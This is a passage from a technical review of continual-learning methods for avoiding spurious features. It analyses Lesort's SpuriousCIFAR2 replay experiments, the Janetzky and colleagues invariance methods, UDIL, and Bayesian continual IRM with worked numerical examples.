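Lesort concludes that replay can deal with spurious features up to a certain level of correlation, but the design of the data supports a narrower conclusion. Lowering the correlation in SpuriousCIFAR2 removes the squares from some images, whereas in the coloured digits it gives some images the wrong colour. At 75%, each SpuriousCIFAR2 task therefore includes thousands of ordinary photographs like those in the test, which can only be classified by their content. Lesort makes a related point when he attributes the success of fine-tuning to each task containing all the information needed.

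A model trained on these data could therefore classify by the square's colour whenever there is a square, use the content of the photograph otherwise, and still do well on the test. High accuracy shows that the model learned to recognise vehicles and animals, but not that it ignores the squares. Testing it on photographs whose squares have the other class's colour would directly measure whether it does.

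### A rule that memorises every colour

The 100% case is harder because a model can fit all the training data without using the content of any photograph. It only has to remember which class each colour belonged to. After ten tasks, this rule covers 20 colours. If no colour appears with opposite labels in different tasks, the rule is right on every image, and with the squared loss its risks are

R₁ = R₂ = … = R₁₀ = 0

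None of the methods that compare environments then penalises the rule. The variance of the risks is zero, so V-REx adds no penalty. The rule is perfect in every environment, so no other classifier can do better and it satisfies the exact form of IRM. The worst group's loss is already zero, so GroupDRO cannot reduce it further. Defining the groups by label and colour does not help, because no image combines a colour with the wrong label.

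Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, but it soon becomes negligible. If the model classifies every image correctly with a logit of 10, the loss is about 0.00005 and the IRMv1 penalty is about 0.0000002.

A rule based on content can at best tie with this one. Raising λ does not break the tie, because it multiplies a penalty of zero. Adding tasks does not break it either, because each new task adds two more colours to memorise. With the coloured digits, however, a colour-only rule makes more errors in one environment than in the other, so its penalties are above zero.

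The combined shortcut in the disjoint version of ConCon works the same way, and even joint training failed there, so the memorising rule can arise in practice. Busch and colleagues found that most errors on clean pictures were on positive ones, as expected from a model that predicts "negative" when it detects no confounder.

Whether the argument applies exactly to SpuriousCIFAR2 depends on whether any colour marks vehicles in one task and animals in another. This could happen, because Lesort drew the colours at random. Ten tasks give 10 × 9 = 90 pairs of a vehicle colour from one task and an animal colour from another. If each draw is equally likely to give any of k colours, the expected number of matching pairs is 90/k, which is practically zero for the roughly 16.7 million colours of a standard digital image.

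However, a network may treat similar shades as the same colour. If it could distinguish only 64 colours, there would be about 1.4 clashes on average. A clash makes the memorising rule wrong on a whole class in one of the two tasks, which is half of that task's images, so the penalties could detect a difference between environments. Even so, the model could use content for the clashing colour and keep memorising the others. The argument should therefore hold closely for SpuriousCIFAR2, unless the network is very bad at telling colours apart.

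In this situation, only a preference among solutions that fit equally well can favour content. This preference can come from an explicit penalty on the features or outputs, from the way gradient descent works, or from pretrained features.

### Explaining the ranking of the methods

The success of spectral decoupling fits this account well. The method penalises large outputs without comparing environments, and the penalty leaves some gradient for learning about vehicles and animals. This learning raises the test score even if the model still relies on the squares as much as before, because the test images have no squares.

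IB-ERM also has a penalty that works in a single environment, but it is less clear why compression would favour content. Recording which of 20 equally common colours an image has takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, while recording the class takes one, so a network whose features record the colour would incur a larger penalty. But a network could instead map each colour directly to a class, and its features would then need only one bit, the same as ideal features based on content.

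There is some separate evidence that compression helps on a stream. Alesiani and colleagues' 2021 method attaches an adjustable gate to each feature and penalises the entropy of the features that pass through. After the first environment, it freezes the network and adjusts only the gates, so it can drop features but not learn new ones. On the coloured digits, it scored 55.1% with two environments, 52.9% with four and 53.3% with six. Meta-experience replay, which combines a buffer with an update designed to reduce interference between tasks, scored 22.8% to 24.5%.

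The gated method clearly relied on colour less than the others. It is harder to say how much it used shape, since shape alone would give 75% and guessing 50%. On coloured versions of two other character datasets, it scored 47.5% and 49.3%.

This account only partly explains IRM's poor results. If the memorising rule incurs no IRM penalty, IRM should do about as well as plain replay, yet it did much worse. The penalty probably made performance worse, because it is the main difference between IB-ERM, which was among the best methods, and IB-IRM, which was among the worst. Some doubt remains because Lesort tuned the two methods separately. Chen and colleagues found that IRMv1 does not learn new features from scratch, which may be one reason for the harm.

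GroupDRO's gain is the hardest to explain. The memorising rule scores as well as any other on GroupDRO's objective, so the gain must come from what happens before the losses reach zero, or from something outside the objective. One possible explanation is that GroupDRO gives old tasks more influence. When the model learns a new pair of colours and starts to forget the old ones, the losses on the replayed tasks rise and GroupDRO gives those tasks more weight. The model then has to fit many colours at once, and learning what a vehicle looks like may become easier than memorising every colour.

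How large this effect could be depends on how many old images plain replay uses. Lesort describes a sampler that balances the classes, but the two classes in SpuriousCIFAR2 are already the same size, so balancing them does not by itself give old tasks a larger share. If each task added 200 images to the buffer and the sampler did not balance tasks, old images would make up 0.4% of the data in the second task and 3.5% in the tenth. Weighting all ten tasks equally would raise the share in the tenth task to 90%.

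In that case, random batches would also undermine the comparison between environments. During the second task, about 77% of 64-image batches would contain no old images, and V-REx, for example, would have no penalty on those batches. Drawing a fixed number of images from each task would avoid this.

Tuning could also explain some of GroupDRO's gain, because Lesort searched more widely for GroupDRO's learning rate than for plain replay's. A fair test would give plain replay the same search and the same share of old images in each batch. If GroupDRO still performed better, its changing weights would explain the difference.

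### Fewer kinds of image, dropout and pretraining

In the main experiment, every task contained all ten of the original CIFAR-10 classes. Lesort also tested tasks with fewer classes, with squares on 75% of the images. At the minimum, 20%, each task had two original classes, one for each label, such as cars and deer. He drew the classes at random for each task, so a class could appear again in a later task.

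This makes the stream partially observable, which should make learning harder. But coverage had little effect, and replay and fine-tuning were the best methods at every level of coverage. Lesort suggests that replay restores the missing variety by bringing back examples from earlier tasks. This may explain the replay results, but it cannot explain those of fine-tuning, which has no buffer. Features learned from cars and deer may work fairly well for other vehicles and animals.

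Lesort then returned to the 100% case and tried two additions to plain replay. The first was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's features during training so that the model cannot depend heavily on a few of them. He tried rates of 25%, 50% and 75% just before the last layer, and none improved the results. This contrasts with spectral decoupling, which is also meant to make a network use more features. Dropout can encourage a network to spread information about colour over many units, so that some of it remains when some units are switched off, but it does not require those units to represent anything else.

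The second addition, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, raised accuracy considerably. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of similar objects without the squares. A network that starts with good features for objects can learn the new labels quickly without first discovering a tiny square. In terms of the memorising argument, pretraining changes which of two equally good solutions is easier to reach.

This remedy requires trusted data from a similar domain, and it works best when pretraining does not require the network to represent the spurious feature. Lesort points out that it would not filter out a colour that is misleading in one task but useful in another. Pretraining also did not prevent the loss of accuracy in his frozen-feature experiment on local spurious features.

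Lesort himself warns against using SpuriousCIFAR2 as a benchmark for robustness. The squares are so simple that a special processing step, such as encoding the images with a pretrained model, could remove their influence without solving the general problem. In his view, a proper benchmark needs spurious features that are easy for a model to learn but harder to detect or ignore. The four-page version he published in 2023 keeps the definitions of spurious and local spurious features but leaves out the SpuriousCIFAR2 experiments.

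### Later tests

No one appears to have published a direct replication, so the ranking at 100% comes from one artificial dataset and one set of experiments. Lesort's code repository, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *CL_Visualization* (2021), includes a scenario for spurious features and an option for IB-IRM, but its instructions for reproducing results refer to two other papers.

Related work gives little reason to expect more from the buffer alone. *Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning* (del Rio, Hurtado and colleagues, 2023) tested plain replay on generated pictures of ten letters in ten fonts. The network had to name the font, and each task contained different letters. The study kept one font per letter out of training, then tested the network on these ten missing combinations and on familiar ones.

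With buffers of up to 1,000 images, replay could match joint training on familiar combinations of letter and font, but it did not do so on the missing ones. The gap between the two tests grew with buffer size, partly because a larger buffer raises accuracy on familiar combinations. It also illustrates a limit of treating stored tasks as environments. A buffer can restore variation that the stream contained, but it cannot supply the missing combinations, which would show that letter and font are independent.

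The researchers traced much of the problem to the final classifier. They kept the network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its features. When the new classifier's training data included the missing combinations, it recognised fonts well in both tests. When the data lacked them, the gap remained. The features therefore contained enough information to identify the font, but the classifier did not learn to use it correctly from ordinary training data. An invariance penalty on replayed data would be limited by the same lack of evidence.

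Alesiani and colleagues reported in 2023 that IRM and its game version scored below 10% in one sequential experiment, while existing continual learning methods did better but stayed below 25%. In experiments by Javed, White and Bengio, an online version of IRM also failed, even with a buffer.

The most recent evidence comes from Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026), who used six datasets from vision, medicine, manufacturing and ecology. When they combined sequential training with existing methods for learning invariant features, they found "only limited benefits" on unseen domains. Their own methods, designed for sequential training, consistently did better than existing continual learning methods. Accuracy on an unseen domain is only indirect evidence about spurious features, but the limited benefits of the simple combination agree with Lesort's result at moderate correlations,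 where adding an invariance objective to a stream did not beat simpler training.

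## Matching risks, gradients and features across past domains

Janetzky and colleagues got only limited benefits from what they call naive methods, which have no replay buffer. These methods keep a numerical summary of each past domain and compare the current domain with it. The same study, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also introduced tailored methods, which replay stored examples. Both kinds have five variants, based on V-REx, Fishr, CORAL, MMD and ANDMask.

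### Comparing new data with a stored summary

When training on domain k ends, a naive method records a statistic Φ_k for that domain, such as the average loss. While training on a later domain s, it minimises

R_s(f) + λ · (1/(s − 1)) Σ_{k<s} d(φ_s, Φ_k)

R_s is the ordinary loss on the current domain, φ_s is the same statistic for the current batch, and d is a distance. In naive V-REx, d is the squared difference between the current loss and a recorded loss.

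The recorded loss belongs to an older model, so the current model can match it without giving up its shortcut.

The coloured digits give a worked example, with error rates as the risks. A model that follows colour in the 80% environment leaves a stored risk of 0.20. In the 90% environment, colour is wrong on only 10% of images. The model can get back to 0.20 by rejecting colour's advice, and giving the opposite answer, on 12.5% of images:

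0.10 × 0.875 + 0.90 × 0.125 = 0.20

This noisy colour model has no penalty. A shape-only model has an error rate of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.0025. The noisy model has both a lower error and a lower penalty, so no value of λ makes shape the better choice. If the 90% environment comes first, the penalty in the 80% environment is 0.01 for colour and 0.0225 for shape, so the penalty still favours colour.

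Recomputing both risks with the current model closes this loophole. The table shows what happens when a colour model adds the same noise in both environments.

| Colour's answers reversed | Risk in the 80% environment | Risk in the 90% environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 12.5% | 0.275 | 0.200 | 0.075 |
| 25% | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

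Noise makes the colour model's risks equal in the two environments only when the model is guessing. The shape model has a risk of 0.25 in both environments, and when the penalty weight is above 40, it beats the colour model at every level of noise.

This works because the coloured digits look alike in both environments, so the model cannot add noise in only one of them. But a network can easily tell a rotated digit from an upright one, or one hospital's slides from another's. It could then equalise even the recomputed risks by making extra errors only in the domain where its shortcut works best.

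Features and gradients also go out of date. Naive CORAL and MMD record averages of the old network's features, and a later network can reproduce those averages with features that encode something else. The problem is probably worst for gradients, because each one is computed for a particular set of weights. Naive ANDMask records each domain's mean gradient after training on it, when the gradient may be close to zero and its sign mostly noise. By the fourth domain, a threshold above 0.5 requires all four signs to agree, which random signs do one time in eight. The method also averages the old gradients into each update, so it keeps pushing the weights in directions that suited an older model.

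As this suggests, the methods improved little on fine-tuning, if at all. On rotated digits, corrupted photographs and forest data, fine-tuning averaged 38.0% on a domain left out of training. Naive CORAL gained 3.5 points, V-REx 2.4 and Fishr 1.1, while MMD gained nothing and ANDMask lost 19.7. Across all six of the study's datasets, the largest gain was 3.3 points, and ANDMask lost 31.4.

### Recomputing every domain from replay

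The tailored methods keep a buffer with a separate compartment for each past domain. As in the replay version of V-REx described in the previous section, they recalculate every domain's statistic with the current model at each step. L_replay is the ordinary loss on current and replayed examples together, and P penalises differences between the domains' statistics. The new part is a further loss, which compares each past domain's statistic with a reference from the time when the model learned that domain, and penalises any drift. The combined objective is

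L_replay(f) + λ · P(φ₁, …, φ_s) + β · Σ_{k<s} d(φ_k, Φ_k)

The last term, the alignment loss, uses old records as the naive penalty does, but compares them with replayed examples from the same domain rather than with new data. Janetzky and colleagues added it because small replay batches give noisy statistics, and these statistics drift as the network changes.

| Variant | Penalty across domains | Alignment with the past |
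|---|---|---|
| V-REx | variance of the domains' losses | outputs on replayed examples stay close to the old outputs |
| Fishr | differences in the variance of last-layer gradients | pattern of gradient variances stays similar |
| CORAL | differences in the means and covariances of features | each domain's means and covariances stay close to their old values |
| MMD | differences in average features after a random transformation that approximates a Gaussian kernel | each domain's average stays close to its old value |
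| ANDMask | no added term; a mask weakens updates where gradient signs disagree | outputs on replayed examples stay close to the old outputs |

Alignment can counteract the variance penalty if the old model relied on a shortcut. Suppose that in the two-bit version of the coloured digits, the model finished training on the 80% environment with a colour weight of 0.6 and no shape weight. With only the mean squared loss and the variance penalty, the best shape-only prediction has a lower total loss than every colour-only prediction once λ exceeds 48. Adding the alignment loss with β = 1 raises this threshold to about 580, because a shape-only model cannot reproduce the old outputs.

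Janetzky and colleagues searched values of β from 1 to 1,000 for V-REx, and values of λ up to 100,000. In the two-bit example, any β above about 100 would require a λ above 100,000. These numbers do not apply to real networks, which use a different loss and produce outputs on a different scale, but the conflict still arises. The same conflict makes elastic weight consolidation preserve a colour weight.

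### Results on unseen domains

In all six datasets the classes stay the same while the domain changes. Janetzky and colleagues trained the model on the source domains one after another, then tested it on a domain it had never seen. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method, chose the best one on held-out data from the source domains, and repeated the process three times. This keeps information about the test domain out of the tuning, but it favours any shortcut that works in every source domain.

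The table gives the mean and standard error over three runs for CORAL, the best tailored method, and ER-ACE, a form of replay that was the best existing continual learning method in the comparison. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for the wafer score, which is a macro F1 and gives each class equal weight. The last row is recalculated from the rows above it.

| Test domain | Fine-tuning | ER-ACE | Tailored CORAL | Joint training |
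|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 75° | 39.5 ± 1.7 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 72.8 ± 2.6 | 81.3 ± 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with new corruptions | 66.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 1.1 | 68.5 ± 1.7 | 70.6 ± 0.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs with new corruptions | 18.5 ± 2.6 | 29.0 ± 1.2 | 25.0 ± 2.8 | 31.8 ± 0.3 |
| Silicon wafers from new production lots | 82.8 ± 0.3 | 85.4 ± 0.4 | 84.8 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.4 |
| Forest type in a new wilderness area | 8.1 ± 0.0 | 37.7 ± 0.6 | 45.2 ± 3.9 | – |
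| Lymph-node slides from a new hospital | 86.9 ± 2.1 | 90.3 ± 1.5 | 91.7 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.8 |
| Average of all six | 50.4 | 62.8 | 64.7 | – |
| Average without the forest data | 58.8 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 73.6 |

Tailored V-REx averaged 63.4% and MMD 63.1%, both less than a point ahead of ER-ACE. ANDMask (60.9%) and Fishr (60.3%) scored below ER-ACE, so the paper's claim that its methods "consistently outperform" existing ones is too strong.

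Even CORAL's lead of 1.9 points is uncertain. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points. CORAL is also the best of five variants, and selecting the best one biases the lead upward. Two-thirds of the lead comes from the forest data, where CORAL's results varied a lot. Without that dataset, the lead is 0.7 points.

On the five datasets where both have results, joint training averages 73.6%, which is 5.0 points above CORAL and 5.8 above ER-ACE. The paper's reported averages put CORAL 8.6 points behind, but they are not directly comparable, because joint training's 73.3% includes no forest result and the other averages cover six datasets. The joint method also uses a different algorithm, URM, so the gap does not isolate the drop caused by learning in sequence.

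Janetzky and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller buffers on three datasets, retuning each method. With half the usual buffer, the best variant (V-REx) averaged 57.5% and the best baseline 53.8%. With a quarter of the buffer, the averages were 58.4% and 54.8%. These leads are about as large as the full-buffer lead on the same datasets, which is fairly good evidence that the approach works with a small memory. The individual results are less consistent. V-REx scored higher with the quarter-size buffer than with the half-size one, and its standard error on rotated digits with the quarter-size buffer was 8.1 points. Three of the five variants also fell below the best baseline at that size.

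CORAL led the best baseline by 1.3 points when the researchers halved the number of training steps. The ranking changed completely when they chose other test domains, so the results give little basis for choosing a variant. On those domains, ANDMask came first with 59.8%, 0.5 points ahead of the best baseline, while CORAL fell to 57.9%, below three replay baselines.

### Which part of the method helps

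The tailored versions scored about 9 to 12 points higher than the naive ones on the six datasets, leaving aside ANDMask, whose naive version failed. But only the tailored versions use replay, and most of the improvement probably comes from that. ER-ACE, which has replay but no invariance penalty, beats fine-tuning by 12.4 points, while tailored CORAL beats fine-tuning by 14.3.

Janetzky and colleagues did not test their method without the invariance penalty. They argue that it would then have no statistics to align and would become ordinary replay, for which they point to the ER-ACE results. But their formula allows λ to be zero while β is nonzero, and a program can calculate a statistic without penalising differences in it.

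For V-REx, that missing version would be close to DER++, which replays examples with both their labels and the network's old outputs. The comparison omits DER++, so it cannot show that V-REx adds anything to that method.

They did remove the alignment loss, on rotated digits and the forest data. The table gives average accuracy over the two.

| Variant | Replay and penalty | Replay, penalty and alignment |
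|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Fishr | 56.1 | 47.8 |
| CORAL | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| MMD | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| ANDMask | 52.5 | 57.6 |
| Average of the five | 52.8 | 54.8 |

ER-ACE averaged 52.6% on the same two datasets, so replay with an invariance penalty was no better, on average, than replay without one. Alignment helped four variants but hurt Fishr by 8.3 points. Since alignment resembles standard protections against forgetting, these results support preserving old knowledge more than they support invariance. Two datasets with three runs each are too few to settle the question, but testing replay and alignment without the penalty would take little compute.

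In another test, the researchers refreshed the reference statistics at the end of every domain, using the current model and the buffer. Average scores over five datasets fell by 3 to 9 points for the four variants tested, with large losses on the wafers. The old statistics therefore seem useful as a fixed reference for old data, though they are a poor target for new data. The refreshed statistics also came from far fewer examples, which may account for part of the drop.

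Varying λ and β often changed accuracy by less than two points. Janetzky and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the penalty has little influence. On the forest data, V-REx's accuracy hardly changed over a very wide range of λ, while CORAL's varied by more than 20 points.

### Whether the methods avoided shortcuts

Janetzky and colleagues conclude that their methods help to avoid shortcut learning. They reason that nearly all the methods did well enough on the source domains, so the better results on new domains must come from learning "the underlying causal mechanisms". This does not follow, because a model can also do better on a new domain by forgetting less, overfitting less, or learning features that tolerate blur and rotation.

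The study could not separate these explanations, because none of its datasets has a labelled spurious feature. Its opening diagram shows a model misled by colour, but the experiments do not include the coloured digits or anything like them. For rotated digits, the researchers suggest that the naive methods relied on pixel positions, but they did not test this. Rotating a digit also changes how it looks without creating a false link to its label.

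The ranking of the variants also fits their explanation poorly. CORAL came first in the main comparison, even though its penalty does not use the labels and cannot remove the field's best-known shortcut, colour in the coloured digits.

The forest data best support their claim. The six classes are balanced, so guessing would score about 17%, but fine-tuning scored only 8.1%. A model that does this much worse than guessing has probably learned relations that mislead in the new area. Replay raised the score to 37.7%, which suggests that many of those relations were local to one part of the stream. CORAL reached 45.2%, although its accuracy on the source areas was only 63.2%, compared with 81.5% for ER-ACE. One would expect a model that had given up a shortcut to do worse on familiar data and better on new data.

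One would also expect this from a model that had memorised less, since the source scores come from the training examples. This dataset has named columns, such as elevation and soil type, so an experimenter could easily test the two explanations by shuffling one column at a time in the test data and checking whether CORAL's predictions change less than ER-ACE's.

The other continual learning scores do not favour the tailored methods. Backward transfer, the change in accuracy on earlier domains after further training, was positive for every tailored method, but fine-tuning averaged 11.3 points, more than any tailored variant.

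Salaudeen and colleagues recommend a better kind of test, using datasets built around natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The coloured digits would also work if colour predicted the label in the same direction throughout the stream and in the opposite direction in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows why the direction matters. Adding a 70% environment to the 80% and 90% ones left a large gap between accuracy in the reversed environment and in the others, but adding a second reversed environment nearly closed it. A long stream is therefore no easier than a short one if the shortcut never fails in it.

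### Earlier work and the claim to be first

The paper claims too broadly that it is, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to develop domain-invariant representation methods for continual learning. In 2022, Lesort had already combined replay with IRM, GroupDRO and three other methods, and tested them with a known spurious feature. Alesiani and colleagues extended IRM to environments that arrive in sequence. The paper does not cite either work.

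It does cite Shi and Wang (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory*, as a source for its choice of datasets. Their method, UDIL, also matches features across current and replayed domains. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess which domain a feature vector came from, and trains the main network to make that guess harder. The strength of this matching depends on weights that the method learns for each past domain. They come from an upper limit on the total error over all domains, which adds up three ways of estimating the error on old data:

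- the loss on stored examples
- disagreement with the old model on stored examples
- disagreement with the old model on current data, plus a term for how far the domains differ

Only the last of these three estimates requires the domains to be alike, so giving it more weight leads to stronger matching. Shi and Wang showed that existing methods correspond to fixed choices of the three weights. Plain replay uses only the first estimate, Learning without Forgetting uses only the last, and DER++ weights the first two equally.

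On 20 rotations of the digits, with a buffer of 400 images, UDIL averaged 86.6% and DER++ 84.3%. On photographs of household objects from 11 settings, the scores were 82.1% and 78.6%. When the pixels were shuffled differently in each domain, UDIL scored slightly below DER++, which Shi and Wang attribute to the lack of a meaningful relation between the domains. These averages cover domains that the model had trained on. For the household objects, they also report forward transfer, which is performance on domains the model has not yet trained on, and there UDIL scored 31.2% and DER++ 22.5%. None of these results measures reliance on a spurious feature, since the discriminator, like CORAL, does not use the labels.

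Two papers from 2022 are also closely related. *On Generalizing Beyond Domains in Cross-Domain Continual Learning* aimed for accuracy on an unseen domain, using learned measures of similarity between examples. In *Learning Unforgotten Domain-Invariant Representations for Online Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues addressed a similar problem, adapting to an unlabelled target domain.

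A narrower claim to be first seems fair, because none of these earlier works adapts V-REx, Fishr or ANDMask to a stream, or compares several kinds of invariance penalty on the same unseen domains.

### Other recent methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 have the same goal but don't match whole domains, mostly for streams where new classes arrive. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* removes the directions in feature space that are most sensitive to whether an image is real or generated.

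Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sample Relational Fusion*, create new training images by blending. When the network is confident about an image, their method keeps the regions that contribute most to the prediction and mixes the rest with an image of the same class from another domain:

x̂ = M ⊙ x + ½(1 − M) ⊙ (x + x̃)

The mask M is 1 in the important regions and 0 elsewhere, x̃ is the other image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blended image keeps its label, so the network learns that the less important regions can vary. This should help if the network already relies on the object. But if it recognises cows by their pasture, the mask will keep the pasture and blend part of the cow with the other image. Xie, Wang and colleagues report competitive accuracy on standard benchmarks, but those results do not measure how often this happens. Their setting is also easier in that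 each task contains several domains at once.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning*, study a stream of tasks that comes closer to testing a known shortcut. Each task has its own classes, and all its training images come from one domain. The model might see some objects only as sketches and others only as photographs. Style then helps predict the class during training, but the model is tested on every class in every style.

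Existing methods did well on the styles they had seen for each class, but most did much worse on the others. Methods designed for changing domains did no better than the rest, and some of the simplest methods did best. To address this, Yan and colleagues store content and style information separately, taken from different layers of a pretrained network. They use it to transform the features of each class into the styles of other tasks, so that the classifier trains on combinations of class and style missing from the stream.

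They report large improvements from adding this step to existing methods. Because the experimenters control the link between class and style, these gains are more direct evidence about a shortcut than those of Janetzky and colleagues. The gains still do not show how much each prediction depends on style, which would require changing an image's style but not its content.

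## Carrying the invariance constraint forward in a Bayesian prior

A learner can store a probability distribution over its parameters instead of old examples. The distribution records which parameter values fit the earlier data and how precisely those data determine each value. In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, Alesiani, Yu and Niepert pass such a distribution from one environment to the next and add IRM's invariance constraint to each update.

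### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

Bayes' rule can process data in stages. If θ stands for the parameters and D_t for the data of task t, then

p(θ | D₁, …, D_t) ∝ p(θ | D₁, …, D_{t−1}) · p(D_t | θ)

The first factor on the right is the posterior after the earlier tasks. It acts as the prior for the new task, so a learner that has the posterior no longer needs the old data.

The exact posterior of a neural network is too complicated to compute. Variational continual learning (VCL), which Nguyen, Li, Bui and Turner introduced in *Variational Continual Learning* (2017), replaces it with a simpler distribution q_t, typically a separate Gaussian for each parameter. For each task, VCL maximises an objective that *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) writes as

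Σₙ E_{θ∼q_t}[log p(yₙ | θ, xₙ)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

The first term rewards a good fit to the new data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q(θ)) dθ

For a Gaussian with mean μ, the part of this penalty that depends on the mean is (μ − μ_old)²/(2σ_old²). Like the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), it pulls the mean towards its old value, with a strength of 1/σ_old². If the old data left little uncertainty about the colour weight, σ_old is small and the weight is hard to change.

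VCL can also keep a small sample of old examples, called a coreset. The learner leaves these examples out of the main update and trains on them just before making predictions. It does not pass this last adjustment on to the next task, so no example counts twice (*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, 2025).

### What perfect updating would achieve

VCL protects against forgetting, but even a perfect version would not stop the model from relying on colour in the coloured digits. In the two-bit version, with 1,000 images per environment and exact Bayesian updating, the average weights after the 80% environment are about 0.35 for shape and 0.49 for colour. After the 90% environment, they are 0.29 and 0.60. Training on both environments at once gives the same result, and so does reversing their order. The model follows colour whenever the two features disagree, so it would score 10% in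 the reversed test environment.

The stored distribution contains evidence against colour. In a colour-only model, the weight after the first environment is 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, but a weight of 0.80 fits the second environment. In a shape-only model, a weight of 0.50 fits both. A learner could treat the mismatch between the two colour weights as a warning about colour, but Bayes' rule combines them into 0.70.

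Real networks do not come close to perfect updating. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) replaced VCL's approximation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, and fitted a distribution to the samples to serve as the next prior, but the networks still forgot. The paper also gave simple examples in which exact inference performed poorly because the model's assumptions were wrong. The coloured digits are such a case, because the model assumes a fixed relation between colour and label. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that neither VCL's Gaussians nor the approximation behind EWC captured enough of the posterior for sequential updating.

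### IRM as a zero-gradient constraint

IRM requires the classifier w to be optimal in every environment for the chosen features Φ. Alesiani and colleagues replace this requirement with a condition on the gradient:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: ∇_w Rₑ(w∘Φ) = 0 in every training environment e

A zero gradient is necessary for a minimum, and it is sufficient if the loss is convex in w, as it is for a linear classifier with cross-entropy. Making w a single number and replacing the constraint with a penalty gives IRMv1.

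The variational form replaces Φ and w with distributions q_Φ and q_w, and adds a KL penalty for each:

minimise Σₑ { E[Rₑ(w∘Φ)] + β KL(q_Φ ‖ p_Φ) + β KL(q_w ‖ p_w) },
subject to: ∇ { E[Rₑ(w∘Φ)] + β KL(q_w ‖ p_w) } = 0 with respect to q_w, in every e

When all environments are available together, p_Φ and p_w are ordinary priors. When environments arrive one at a time, the learner uses only the current environment's data, and the distributions from the previous environment replace the priors.

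### The alternating solver

To solve the constrained problem, Alesiani and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into smaller ones and then makes their solutions agree. Each environment gets its own copy w_e of the classifier. A running total u_e records how far the copy has differed from the shared classifier w, and another, v_e, records its gradients. Without the distributions, one round looks like this:

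1. Update the features Φ by gradient descent on the ordinary loss, summed over environments.
2. In each environment, update w_e to lower Rₑ(w_e∘Φ) + (ρ₀/2)‖w_e − w + u_e‖² + (ρ₁/2)‖∇Rₑ(w_e∘Φ) + v_e‖².
3. Set w to the average of w_e + u_e over the environments.
4. Add w_e − w to u_e, and add the current gradient to v_e.

The totals grow with repeated violations, pushing the copies harder towards equal weights and zero gradients. If colour were the only feature, the copies would need weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so no shared classifier could satisfy the constraint. In IRM, this conflict is the reason to discard colour. But the first step of the published algorithm trains the features on the ordinary loss alone, so the conflict affects the features only through the classifier.

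The solver worked well on a small problem with joint data. The problem was a four-dimensional version of Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The squared error for the causal part was 0.183 with the new formulation, 0.280 with IRM and 0.827 with ERM.

The streaming version has only the current environment's copy. Its third step becomes

w = ½(w_e + u_e + w̄)

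where w̄ is the final classifier from the previous environment. This looks like a compromise between old and new, but u_e can cancel it. Suppose that colour is the only feature, the old weight is 0.6 and the current environment calls for 0.8. Leaving out the KL penalty, the updates settle at w_e = 0.8 and u_e = 0.2, because ½(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.8. The copy agrees with w and its gradient is zero, so the solver has nothing left to correct, even though 0.8 is not optimal in the old environment.

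The KL penalty would pull the weight back towards 0.6, but VCL has that penalty too. Once the streaming solver converges, its solution satisfies the conditions for a minimum of VCL's objective, apart from the coefficient β, so the zero-gradient constraint adds nothing at that point. Any advantage over VCL has to come from the choice of β, the other settings or the path training takes.

### The argument from successive projections

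Alesiani and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect invariance from the KL penalty. It concerns the support of a distribution, meaning the set of models to which it gives non-zero probability. The argument has three steps:

1. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if p gives probability to models that q rules out.
2. The distribution in a family P that is closest to q, called its projection, can therefore include only models allowed by both P and q.
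3. If each environment has its own family and the learner projects onto one after another, the final distribution can include only models that every environment allows.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen had earlier proposed using a similar intersection across environments to find causal variables. Intersecting across environments would exclude a spurious rule that fits one environment but not another, even though the learner never trains on the two together.

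The argument works well if the learner can rule models out completely. Take a predictor s·X₁ + c·X₂ in the two-bit example, and let each environment allow only the predictors with no IRMv1 penalty:

80% environment: s² + c² + 0.6sc − 0.5s − 0.6c = 0
90% environment: s² + c² + 0.8sc − 0.5s − 0.8c = 0

Each equation allows infinitely many predictors, most of which use colour. Subtracting one equation from the other gives c(s − 1) = 0, so either c = 0 or s = 1. Setting s = 1 gives c² = −0.5, which is impossible, so c must be zero. This leaves only two predictors, the shape-only prediction 0.5·X₁ and the one that always outputs zero. A learner that could carry the full set of allowed predictors forward could eliminate colour without old images.

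However, the experiments use Gaussians. A Gaussian gives every parameter value nonzero probability density, so its support is the whole space. The intersection of any number of such supports is also the whole space, so the theorem, though still true, does not rule out any parameter values.

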